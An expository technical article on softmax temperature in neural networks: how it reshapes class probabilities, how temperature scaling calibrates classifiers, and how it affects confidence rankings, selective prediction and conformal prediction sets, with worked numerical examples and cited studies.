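# Softmax temperature: calibration, sharpening at inference time, and effects on learned representations

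## Logits, softmax, temperature and calibration

A neural network that classifies photographs produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The temperature is a positive number that divides the scores before the softmax is applied. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the top class. Engineers use temperature to correct the confidence of classifiers, and the popular Python machine learning library Scikit-learn includes it for that purpose. Temperature also controls how random a chatbot's text is. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) notes that the technical reports of GPT-4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral all mention temperature.

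### From an input to probabilities

Take a photograph x and a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and fox. The layers of the network transform the pixels step by step into a list of numbers, the activations just before the scores. These are the features, h(x), or the network's representation of the photograph. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but two will do here: let h(x) = (1, 2). The last layer holds a table of weights W with one row per class, and multiplying each row by the features gives the score of that class:

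$$z = W\,h(x)$$

With the rows (0, 1) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (2, −1) for fox, the scores come out as 2, 1 and 0. (Most networks also add a constant to each score, which this example leaves out.) The scores are the logits. They can be negative and they have no fixed scale, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum, which makes the results add to one:

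$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The classifier predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67.

Bridle recommended this function for the output of classifiers in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1989). It is called softmax because it keeps the scores in the same order and is a smooth version of picking the largest. Its output depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (5, 4, 3) give the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0), because the extra factor of e³ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

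### Adding a temperature

With a temperature T the formula becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and T = 1 gives back the ordinary softmax. The logits (2, 1, 0) then produce, with rounding:

| T | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The pattern follows from the ratio of any two probabilities, which is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so T only scales the gaps between logits. Cat's logit is one higher than dog's, which makes cat 2.7 times as probable as dog at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times at T = 2.

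As T goes to infinity, the gaps between the scaled logits shrink to zero and the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K, here a third. As T goes to 0, the gaps grow without bound and all the probability goes to the class with the largest logit, or is split equally if classes tie for the largest. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that offers a "temperature of 0" has to pick the class with the largest logit instead.

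Many papers multiply the logits by the inverse temperature β = 1/T, which is the same as dividing by T. Mattei and Loureiro show that a temperature can also be applied without access to the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new sum. For example, taking the square roots of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and rescaling them to add to one gives the T = 2 row of the table.

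Multiplying all the logits by a constant c has the same effect as changing the temperature from T to T/c. For example, doubling either the weights in W or the features makes the logits (4, 2, 0), which at T = 1 give the same probabilities as the T = 0.5 row. So a temperature means little unless we know how large the logits are. A network whose logits grow during training becomes more confident even if T is fixed, which is why the overall size of the logits, the logit norm, comes up repeatedly in research on temperature.

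### Calibration

Is 0.67 the right number? One photograph cannot settle it, since the animal either is a cat or isn't. The question makes sense only over many predictions. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

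*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a simple example of calibration, in which a classifier makes ten predictions with confidence 0.7 and gets seven right. The classifier would be overconfident if it got fewer than seven right and underconfident if it got more.

This definition covers only the top class and is the weakest of those in use. Lane also describes a class-wise version, in which the probabilities for each class must be calibrated separately. Of all the photographs with a dog probability of 0.24, for example, 24% should show dogs. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Among photographs that get exactly (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), 67% should be cats, 24% dogs and 9% foxes. The difference matters less for animal photographs than for medical diagnoses, where the third most likely diagnosis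 may be the fatal one. Most of the literature nevertheless uses the top-class definition, and "calibration" without qualification means that here too.

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share the same value, and researchers group predictions into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence in that bin. A perfectly calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it because its accuracy is lower than its confidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

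Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the counts back in. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
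|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.10. On average, the classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points.

That figure may partly reflect chance. With 30 predictions and a true rate of 0.70, the middle bin's accuracy would typically differ from 0.70 by about 0.08 by chance, so its gap of 0.10 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The top bin's gap is stronger evidence, at about four times what chance would typically produce. Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero on a finite sample.

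The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, so two values are comparable only if they use the same binning. If 14 of the 20 predictions in the first row were correct, the classifier would be underconfident there by 0.20, and the ECE would rise to 0.14. Putting all of those 100 predictions in a single bin would lower the ECE to 0.06, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, leaving a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.72. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists this binning bias among the measure's known faults, along with variants that try to reduce it, such as using bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

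ECE also has a deeper limitation that better binning would not fix. If the three animals are equally common, a useless classifier that ignores the photograph and always gives each animal a probability of one third has an ECE of zero.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), or cross-entropy loss, does penalise such a classifier. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, averaged over all examples, and lower is better. Bridle interprets it this way: if the classifier picked each answer at random according to its own probabilities, minimising the NLL would maximise the chance that it picked every label correctly.

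In the running example, sharpening from T = 1 to T = 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the photograph shows a cat, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if it shows a dog. If photographs with these logits are cats, dogs and foxes in the proportions 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the average loss is 0.83 at T = 1, 0.89 at T = 2 and 0.99 at T = 0.5. The loss is lowest at T = 1 because the predicted probabilities match those proportions. In general, the expected NLL is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which makes it a sensible target both for training a network and for choosing a temperature afterwards. Unlike ECE, though, NLL depends on both calibration and how well the model tells the classes apart, so a low NLL does not guarantee good calibration.

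### Where the idea came from

The word "temperature" comes from physics. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann found that, for a system in thermal equilibrium at temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where k is a constant that converts temperature into units of energy. The softmax with temperature T is this distribution with k set to 1, classes as the states, and negative logits as the energies. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the lowest-energy state, while raising it spreads the probability more evenly over all states.

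The link to calibration is also older than neural networks. In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed a test for probabilistic predictions of yes-or-no events. In its modern form, which *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) sets out, the test fits

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\hat p)$$

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) and $\hat p$ is the prediction. Good predictions need no correction, so α = 0 and β = 1. A slope β below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, for instance, events with a predicted probability of 0.9 happen 75% of the time, and those with a prediction of 0.1 happen 25% of the time. With α at zero, β is exactly an inverse temperature, and the cure for these predictions is T = 2.

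Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, point out that Cox called the slope a measure of spread and never used the word "calibration" for it. They think medical researchers have gone wrong by forgetting this. They added 30 mm Hg to every prediction from an equation for the difference between clinic and home blood pressure. The altered predictions were too high for every patient, yet the slope (here from an ordinary straight-line fit) stayed at 1.015. Of 33 medical validation papers from 2016 and 2017, 17 reported the slope as their only measure of calibration. The same limitation applies to temperature, which adjusts only spread. If events with a predicted probability of 0.5 happen only a quarter of the time, no value of T will correct the prediction, because dividing a logit of zero leaves it at zero.

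Cox's regression detects miscalibration, and a similar regression can correct it. Platt (1999) worked with support vector machines, which are classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. He trained the machine, then fitted an S-shaped curve that maps its scores to probabilities. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, Platt scaling replaces a score z with σ(az + b), where σ is the two-class version of the softmax and a and b are fitted numbers. If b is fixed at zero and a is written as 1/T, this becomes σ(z/T), where T is the temperature.

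Temperature became familiar in deep learning in 2015 through a paper and a blog post. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used a high temperature while training a small network to imitate a large one. A widely read post by Andrej Karpathy applied temperature to generating text with recurrent neural networks, an early kind of language model. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of the day were mostly overconfident and that a single fitted temperature corrected most of the error. They knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibrating probabilistic models, but Mattei and Loureiro trace this use back to Cox.

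### Where a temperature can sit

A temperature can be applied to any softmax, and modern networks contain many. The simplest place is the output of a trained classifier, where one fits T on held-out labelled examples without changing the weights.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use softmax in their attention layers. At each position in a text, an attention layer scores the items it can draw on, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which determine how much each item contributes to the activations at that position. Dividing the scores by a temperature makes the attention sharper or more diffuse without changing the trained weights.

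A language model also ends in a softmax, over tokens (words or pieces of words). To generate text, the software draws a token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A temperature here affects every draw, and therefore also the input to later draws.

Finally, the temperature can be part of the training loss. T then affects every update to the weights, including those in the layers that compute h(x). Hinton and colleagues trained their small network this way, then set T back to 1 when they used it.

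All four uses divide by the temperature in the same way, but they differ in how much of the network's computation follows the division and whether the weights are still being trained. These differences affect whether a use changes the features.

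## What a temperature on the output changes and what it leaves alone

When engineers apply a temperature to the output of a trained classifier, the division comes after the last layer. The network has already computed the features h(x) and the logits z, and neither depends on T. The division only rescales the last layer, because

$$\frac{z}{T} = \frac{W\,h(x)}{T} = \left(\frac{W}{T}\right) h(x)$$

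Dividing the logits by T gives exactly the same probabilities as replacing the last layer's weights W with W/T. (If the last layer also adds constants, they have to be divided by T too.) For the cat, dog and fox classifier, T = 2 turns the rows of W into (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5), and the scaled logits become 1, 0.5 and 0. The features of the photograph are still (1, 2).

Therefore, no test of the features can detect the temperature. Researchers often test features with a linear probe, a separate linear classifier trained on the frozen network's features to see whether they hold some piece of information, such as whether the animal is indoors. The probe receives the same features at every T, so its predictions are the same. Even a probe on the scaled logits could recover everything that a probe on the unscaled logits could, since multiplying its weights by T undoes the division.

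Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes for each input, because T scales the gaps between logits but never reverses them. The predicted class and the accuracy therefore stay the same. So do looser measures such as top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true class is among the five most probable.

Temperature doesn't change a single network's prediction. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that it can change the prediction of an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks, if each network gets its own temperature before averaging. Suppose one network gives cat and dog probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.55, 0.45), so the ensemble predicts "cat". A temperature of 2 on the first network alone changes its probabilities to (0.75, 0.25) and the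 average to (0.475, 0.525). The ensemble now predicts "dog", although neither network's own prediction has changed.

### Why a higher temperature means more uncertainty

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, its entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of the softmax output is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the logits (2, 1, 0), it is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1, 1.02 at T = 2 and 1.095 at T = 10, just below the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.099.

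Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that the entropy can never fall as T rises. It is easiest to write with the inverse temperature β = 1/T. Let Z be the denominator of the softmax, $Z = \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$. Then $\log p_i = \beta z_i - \log Z$, and putting this into the definition of entropy gives

$$H = \log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the mean logit, with each class weighted by its probability. Differentiating log Z with respect to β gives $\mathbb{E}[z]$. The second term gives $-\mathbb{E}[z]$, which cancels it, and a remainder of −β times the derivative of the mean logit. To find that derivative, note that each probability changes at the rate $p_i(z_i - \mathbb{E}[z])$, so classes with above-average logits gain and the others lose. Multiplying by $z_i$ and summing gives the variance of the logits, so

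$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z)$$

A variance is never negative, so entropy falls as β rises, and so rises with T, unless all the logits are equal, in which case it stays constant. The slope with respect to T is Var(z)/T³. The example's logits have a variance of 0.42 at T = 1, so raising T to 1.1 should add about 0.04 to the entropy, and it does.

Entropy can disagree with other measures of uncertainty. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a higher top probability than (0.5, 0.5, 0), which suggests more certainty, but it also has higher entropy, which suggests less. Majorisation is a stricter comparison that rules out such conflicts. It uses running totals of each distribution's probabilities, added from largest to smallest. One distribution majorises another if its running total is at least as large at every step. The running totals are 0.6, 0.8, 1 for the first distribution and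 0.5, 1, 1 for the second, so neither majorises the other.

Two temperatures applied to the same logits never produce such a conflict, because the distribution at the lower temperature always majorises the one at the higher. In the running example, the totals are 0.67, 0.91 and 1 at T = 1, and 0.51, 0.81 and 1 at T = 2. For any class j below the top few, the total probability of the top group divided by $p_j$ is a sum of terms $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$ in which $z_i$ is at least as large as $z_j$. No such term can grow as T rises, so the ratio cannot grow either. Since this holds for every class below the group, the group's total probability cannot grow.

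According to Mattei and Loureiro, Marshall and Olkin found this result in 1965 while studying matrices. Dabah and Tirer (2024) proved it again in terms of running totals in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*. Raising T therefore increases uncertainty by any reasonable measure, including entropy and one minus the top probability.

The guarantee covers one softmax for one input. It can fail for whole texts that a language model generates token by token, and for averages over many inputs. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier sees two photographs, and the cat logit minus the dog logit is 4 for the first and −1 for the second. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 makes each prediction less certain, but it moves the average probability of "cat" further from even, from 0.56 to 0.63. Anyone who uses average probabilities to estimate how common each class is should expect T to shift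 the estimate.

### The closest distribution with a given entropy

Many methods can make a distribution less certain, such as mixing it with the uniform distribution or moving probability from the first class to the second. Temperature is the one that changes the distribution as little as possible for a chosen level of entropy.

"As little as possible" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

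$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Mattei and Loureiro illustrate the result with p = (0.01, 0.09, 0.9) and a target entropy of 0.9. The closest distribution with that entropy is about (0.12, 0.26, 0.62), which comes from setting T ≈ 2.7 and has a divergence of 0.34. Mixing p with the uniform distribution until the entropy reaches 0.9 gives about (0.16, 0.20, 0.64), which has a divergence of 0.38.

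The proof needs little more than the fact that the divergence can't be negative. Writing out the logarithms for the original distribution p, with T = 1, gives

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -H(q) - \sum_i q_i z_i + \log Z$$

The entropy H(q) is fixed and log Z doesn't depend on q, so the closest q is the one with the highest mean logit. Let $p_\beta$ be the tempered distribution with the required entropy, and let q be any other distribution with the same entropy. The divergence of q from $p_\beta$ has the same form, with β in front of the sum, and it is positive. Subtracting the divergence of $p_\beta$ from itself, which is zero, leaves β times the mean logit under $p_\beta$ minus the mean logit under q, so $p_\beta$ has the higher mean logit. In physical terms, it has the lowest average energy for its entropy.

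The theorem assumes that one class is the clear favourite and that no class has a probability of exactly zero. It also applies only to this divergence, and temperature generally isn't the best choice under other measures of distance. A larger limitation for calibration is that the theorem assumes the right entropy is given for each input. A classifier with a single T cannot set the entropy of each photograph separately, and the theorem doesn't imply that the shared T gives each photograph the right entropy.

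### The only linear rescaling that never changes a prediction

Temperature has one adjustable number. A more flexible correction, called matrix scaling, multiplies the list of logits by a K × K matrix M and adds a list of constants b before the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Mz + b)$$

Adding a constant to one logit shifts the probability, which could fix errors that temperature can't, such as a two-class prediction of 0.5 that should be 0.25. But it can also change which class the model predicts. Adding 1.5 to every dog logit would change the logits (2, 1, 0) to (2, 2.5, 0), and the model would classify the cat photograph as a dog.

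Could some cleverly chosen M and b add flexibility without ever changing a prediction? Mattei and Loureiro prove that the answer is no. They require that, for every possible list of logits, the top class is the same before and after the rescaling, and that classes that tie for the top still tie. They then try a few simple lists of logits:

1. If all the logits are zero, every class ties. The output is then just b, so all the constants in b must be equal. The softmax ignores a constant that is the same for every class, so b has no effect.
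2. Give three classes i, j and k a logit of 1 and all others 0. Classes i and k tie, so the sums $M_{ii} + M_{ij} + M_{ik}$ and $M_{ki} + M_{kj} + M_{kk}$ are equal. Now give only i and k a logit of 1. They tie again, so the same sums without $M_{ij}$ and $M_{kj}$ are equal too. Subtracting shows that $M_{ij} = M_{kj}$. Within each column j, then, all the entries off the diagonal are the same number, $\alpha_j$.
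3. If all the logits are 1, every class ties again, so every row of M has the same sum. It follows that the difference between the diagonal entry and $\alpha_j$ is the same in every column. Call this difference β.

With these values the new logit of class i is

$$\beta z_i + \sum_j \alpha_j z_j + \gamma$$

where γ is the shared constant from b. Everything after the first term is the same for all classes and cancels in the softmax, which leaves only βz, a temperature of 1/β. β has to be positive, since otherwise a class with a logit of 1 would lose its lead over classes with a logit of 0. (With only two classes there is no third class for step 2, but the equal row sums in step 3 are enough.)

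The requirement covers every possible list of logits, so a fitted matrix could still leave every prediction on a particular dataset unchanged. A changed prediction also isn't necessarily a bad one if the original classifier makes many mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro therefore recommend temperature over matrix scaling for very accurate classifiers. Under the theorem, a method more flexible than temperature scaling must be nonlinear to guarantee that predictions stay the same. One such method uses a second network to choose a different temperature for each input.

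### Confidence can change order across inputs

Because T preserves the order of classes within each input, it is easy to assume that it also preserves the order of confidence between inputs. With three or more classes, it may not. Take two photographs with these logits:

| | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | (3, 2.5, −10) | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Photograph B | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.40 |

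At T = 1 the classifier is more confident about B, and at T = 5 it is more confident about A. The switch happens at T ≈ 1.44, which is well within the normal range. Dabah and Tirer fitted temperatures between 1.02 and 1.80 to six image classifiers.

The reason is that confidence depends on the gaps between the top logit and all of the others:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)/T}}$$

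Photograph A has one close rival, 0.5 below the top, and one that is hopelessly far behind. B has two rivals, each 1.5 below the top. At a low temperature only the closest rival matters much, and A's is closer. At a high temperature every rival counts, and confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\text{top}} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the plain average of the logits. The order then depends on how far the top logit lies above the average, which is 4.5 for A and only 1 for B.

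With two classes there is only one gap between logits, and a larger gap means higher confidence at every T, so changing T can't reorder items by confidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) correctly limits this claim to cases "with two options". *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, argues more loosely that temperature scaling preserves the ranking because it is monotone. This is true when a moderator chooses between two labels, such as safe and unsafe, but the argument doesn't hold for three.

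### Ranking likely errors

In selective classification, the system accepts the predictions with the highest confidence and abstains on the rest, which go to a person. How well this works depends on whether wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones. Shifting all the confidences up or down makes no difference if the threshold moves with them.

A common measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

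Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, measured how much temperature alone can change it. He trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then divided their logits by various temperatures without retraining. The AUROC, averaged over the ten networks, fell steadily:

| T | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.805 |
| 10 | 0.793 |
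| 15 | 0.789 |
| 30 | 0.784 |

The networks made the same predictions at every temperature, so the whole drop comes from changes in how the inputs are ranked by confidence. Cacioli measured confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities. At very high temperatures, this gap becomes proportional to the difference between the two highest logits. The ranking of inputs then no longer depends on T, so the curve levels off.

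These temperatures are mostly far higher than calibration would require. Cacioli was studying the effect of logit norm and chose T ≈ 15 to shrink the logits to the size found in similar networks trained with a squared-error loss. At T = 2 the networks had lost only 0.011.

By contrast, Galil and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found that temperature scaling mostly improved the AUROC of 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found little effect in either direction. They compared three networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with an ideal ranking that accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of all three networks but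 left their distance from the ideal almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks came closest to the ideal.

Changing the temperature can reorder inputs by confidence, which can make a classifier's mistakes easier or harder to detect, depending on which inputs change places. The effect seems to be small at ordinary temperatures, and better calibration may not make confidence more useful for detecting mistakes or inputs unlike the training data.

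Reordering can also be the goal. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) subtract the average logit from each logit, then divide by the size of the result and by a shared number τ. This gives each input its own temperature, higher for inputs with large logits. If size means the square root of the sum of squares and τ is 1, photograph A gets a temperature of 10.4 and B gets 1.2, so B's confidence is 0.63 and A's is 0.45. No prediction changes, because the method divides all of an input's logits by the same positive number.

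### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of classes instead of one class with a confidence. The set contains the true class with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%. A clear photograph might get {cat} and a blurry one {cat, dog, fox}.

The method starts with a score for how badly a class fits an input. One computes this score for the true classes of, say, 100 held-out examples, sorts the results, and takes the 91st smallest as the threshold. For a new photograph, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its true class will be in the set at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds at any temperature, as long as it is the same for the held-out and new inputs.

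Dabah and Tirer studied three scores. The simplest, LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier), is one minus the probability of the class. APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up the probabilities from the largest down to and including that class's, so in the running example cat scores 0.67, dog 0.91 and fox 1. RAPS adds a penalty to APS to keep the sets small.

Even a perfect 90% overall may hide classes for which the sets do much worse. Dabah and Tirer therefore also measured the coverage gap, the difference between actual coverage and 90%, averaged over the 5% of classes where it was largest. Here are some of their results before and after calibration with temperature:

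| Data and network | Fitted T | APS set size | APS coverage gap (points) | LAC set size | LAC coverage gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 23.1 → 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 13.9 → 12.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 11.1 → 11.2 |

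Calibration nearly doubled the size of the APS sets on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, while making coverage more even across classes. RAPS followed the same pattern, and LAC hardly changed. *LATA* (2026), which tested conformal methods on medical images, likewise found that LAC's set sizes barely changed between T = 0.6 and T = 1.4, while those of APS and RAPS grew.

Better probabilities lead to larger sets because changing T reorders the scores. The threshold is itself one of the scores, so if T changed all the scores but kept their order, every set would stay the same. By the majorisation result, raising T lowers the running totals that APS uses, which also lowers the threshold. Whether a set grows depends on whether its running totals or the threshold fall further. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 at T = 1 and 0.83 at T = 2. At T = 1 the example photograph gets {cat}, because dog's score of 0.91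 is above the threshold. At T = 2 dog's score falls to 0.81, which is below the threshold, so the set becomes {cat, dog}.

Dabah and Tirer argue that this is the typical case. The threshold comes from difficult examples, whose probabilities are already spread out and have less room to change. An ordinary photograph has one dominant class, so its running totals fall further. The fall can be large when there are many classes. If a hundred-class classifier gives one class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, T = 1.5 cuts that probability to 0.48. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, about a third of the sets grew, half stayed the same and a small minority shrank.

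In the published version of their paper, Dabah and Tirer show that the average set size rises with T, peaks and then declines. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports the same pattern for APS on CIFAR-100, but its formula divides probabilities rather than logits, so its values of T aren't comparable. At a very high temperature all the probabilities are nearly equal, so a running total depends almost entirely on how many classes it includes, and every photograph gets a set of about the same size. For the CIFAR-100 network in the table, whose top-5 accuracy is 95.4%, five classes are more than enough to reach 90% coverage. But the sets no longer adapt to the difficulty of the photograph, so they cover the harder classes poorly and the coverage gap widens again.

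The best temperature for calibration is thus generally not the best for conformal sets. *Delving into Temperature Scaling for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) chooses T to bring the true classes' scores close to the threshold, which cut the average size of APS and RAPS sets by nearly half. Dabah and Tirer recommend applying two temperatures to the same logits, one for the confidence that users see and another for the sets. For the sets, they suggest a low temperature if small sets matter most and one near the peak of the size curve if even coverage matters most.

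## Fitting a temperature to calibrate a classifier

A 2005 study found that neural networks were fairly well calibrated on two-class problems, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with the 110-layer ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-110 misclassified only 28% of the test images, compared with 45% for LeNet, but its ECE was higher, at 16.5% compared with 4.9%.

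### Why the networks were overconfident

Training lowers the NLL on the training images. A large network eventually classifies nearly all of them correctly, but the loss is still above zero, and larger logits lower it further. Suppose the cat photograph with logits (2, 1, 0) is in the training set. Making its logits four times as large lowers its loss from 0.41 to 0.02. For a new photograph that has the same logits but shows a dog, the same change raises the loss from 1.41 to 4.02. The network makes almost no such mistakes on the training set by then, so the training loss does little to stop the logits from growing.

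Guo and colleagues saw this while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the data they cut the learning rate tenfold, and both the error and the NLL on test images dropped at once. The test NLL then started to rise again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse but not its predicted classes.

Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew when they added layers or made the layers wider. It was also higher with batch normalisation, which standardises the activations inside a network during training, even though accuracy improved slightly. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. The results for size and weight decay fit the explanation above, since a larger network fits the training labels more easily and smaller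 weights tend to give smaller logits. The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain, and they don't claim to have proved that any of these factors causes miscalibration. Mattei and Loureiro add that in theoretical studies of logistic regression, calibration doesn't simply get worse as the number of parameters grows.

### The procedure

If the main fault is that the logits are too large, dividing them by a number should fix most of it. Temperature scaling finds that number as follows:

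1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run the calibration set through the network once, and store the logits and the true labels.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on these examples when it divides their logits.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by this T before the softmax.

The calibration set can be the validation data that engineers already hold out to choose settings such as the learning rate. The training images are unsuitable because the network gets nearly all of them right, so fitting on them would give a T that is too low. The method assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set.

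Here is a small example. A cat-or-dog classifier gives its top class a lead of 2 over the other class on half of the calibration photographs, and a lead of 4 on the other half. The lowest NLL is at T = 1.98:

| Lead of the top logit | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The ECE falls from 0.13 to 0.025. Some error remains because the first group would need T = 2.36 and the second T = 1.82, so a single temperature can't calibrate both exactly.

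### Why there is only one best temperature

The search in step 3 is easy because the loss is a convex function of the inverse temperature β = 1/T. For n calibration examples, the average NLL is

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log Z_i - \beta z_{i,y_i}\bigr]$$

where $Z_i$ is the denominator of the softmax for example i and $z_{i,y_i}$ is the logit of its true class. As in the entropy proof above, the first two derivatives of log Z are the mean and the variance of the logits, so

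$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_i[z] - z_{i,y_i}\bigr), \qquad L''(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\text{Var}_i(z)$$

A variance can't be negative, so the curve never bends downwards, and any point where its slope is zero is the lowest point. Plotted against T, the curve still has only one minimum, although it isn't convex because it flattens out towards log K at high temperatures. Nearly any standard search method will find the minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

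The code that Guo and colleagues released for fitting the temperature often stopped before reaching the minimum. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, tested it on 1,365 tabular classification tasks. It raised the average NLL by 0.028, while their own implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The maintainers of the released code fixed it after hearing of the problem.

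The slope is zero when the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the model's own probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is equivalent to the observed NLL being equal to the expected NLL. The expected NLL is what the loss would average if the labels were drawn at random from the model's probabilities, which is also the average entropy of the predictions. In the cat-or-dog example, the expected NLL at T = 1 is 0.23 but the observed NLL is 0.57. At T = 1.98, both are 0.47.

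This condition concerns only an average. In the table above, at T = 1.98, the classifier is still slightly overconfident on the first group and slightly underconfident on the second.

### A calibration set without errors

If the classifier gets every calibration example right, the true class always has the largest logit, and lowering T always lowers the loss. The best temperature is then zero, which would make the classifier completely certain of every prediction.

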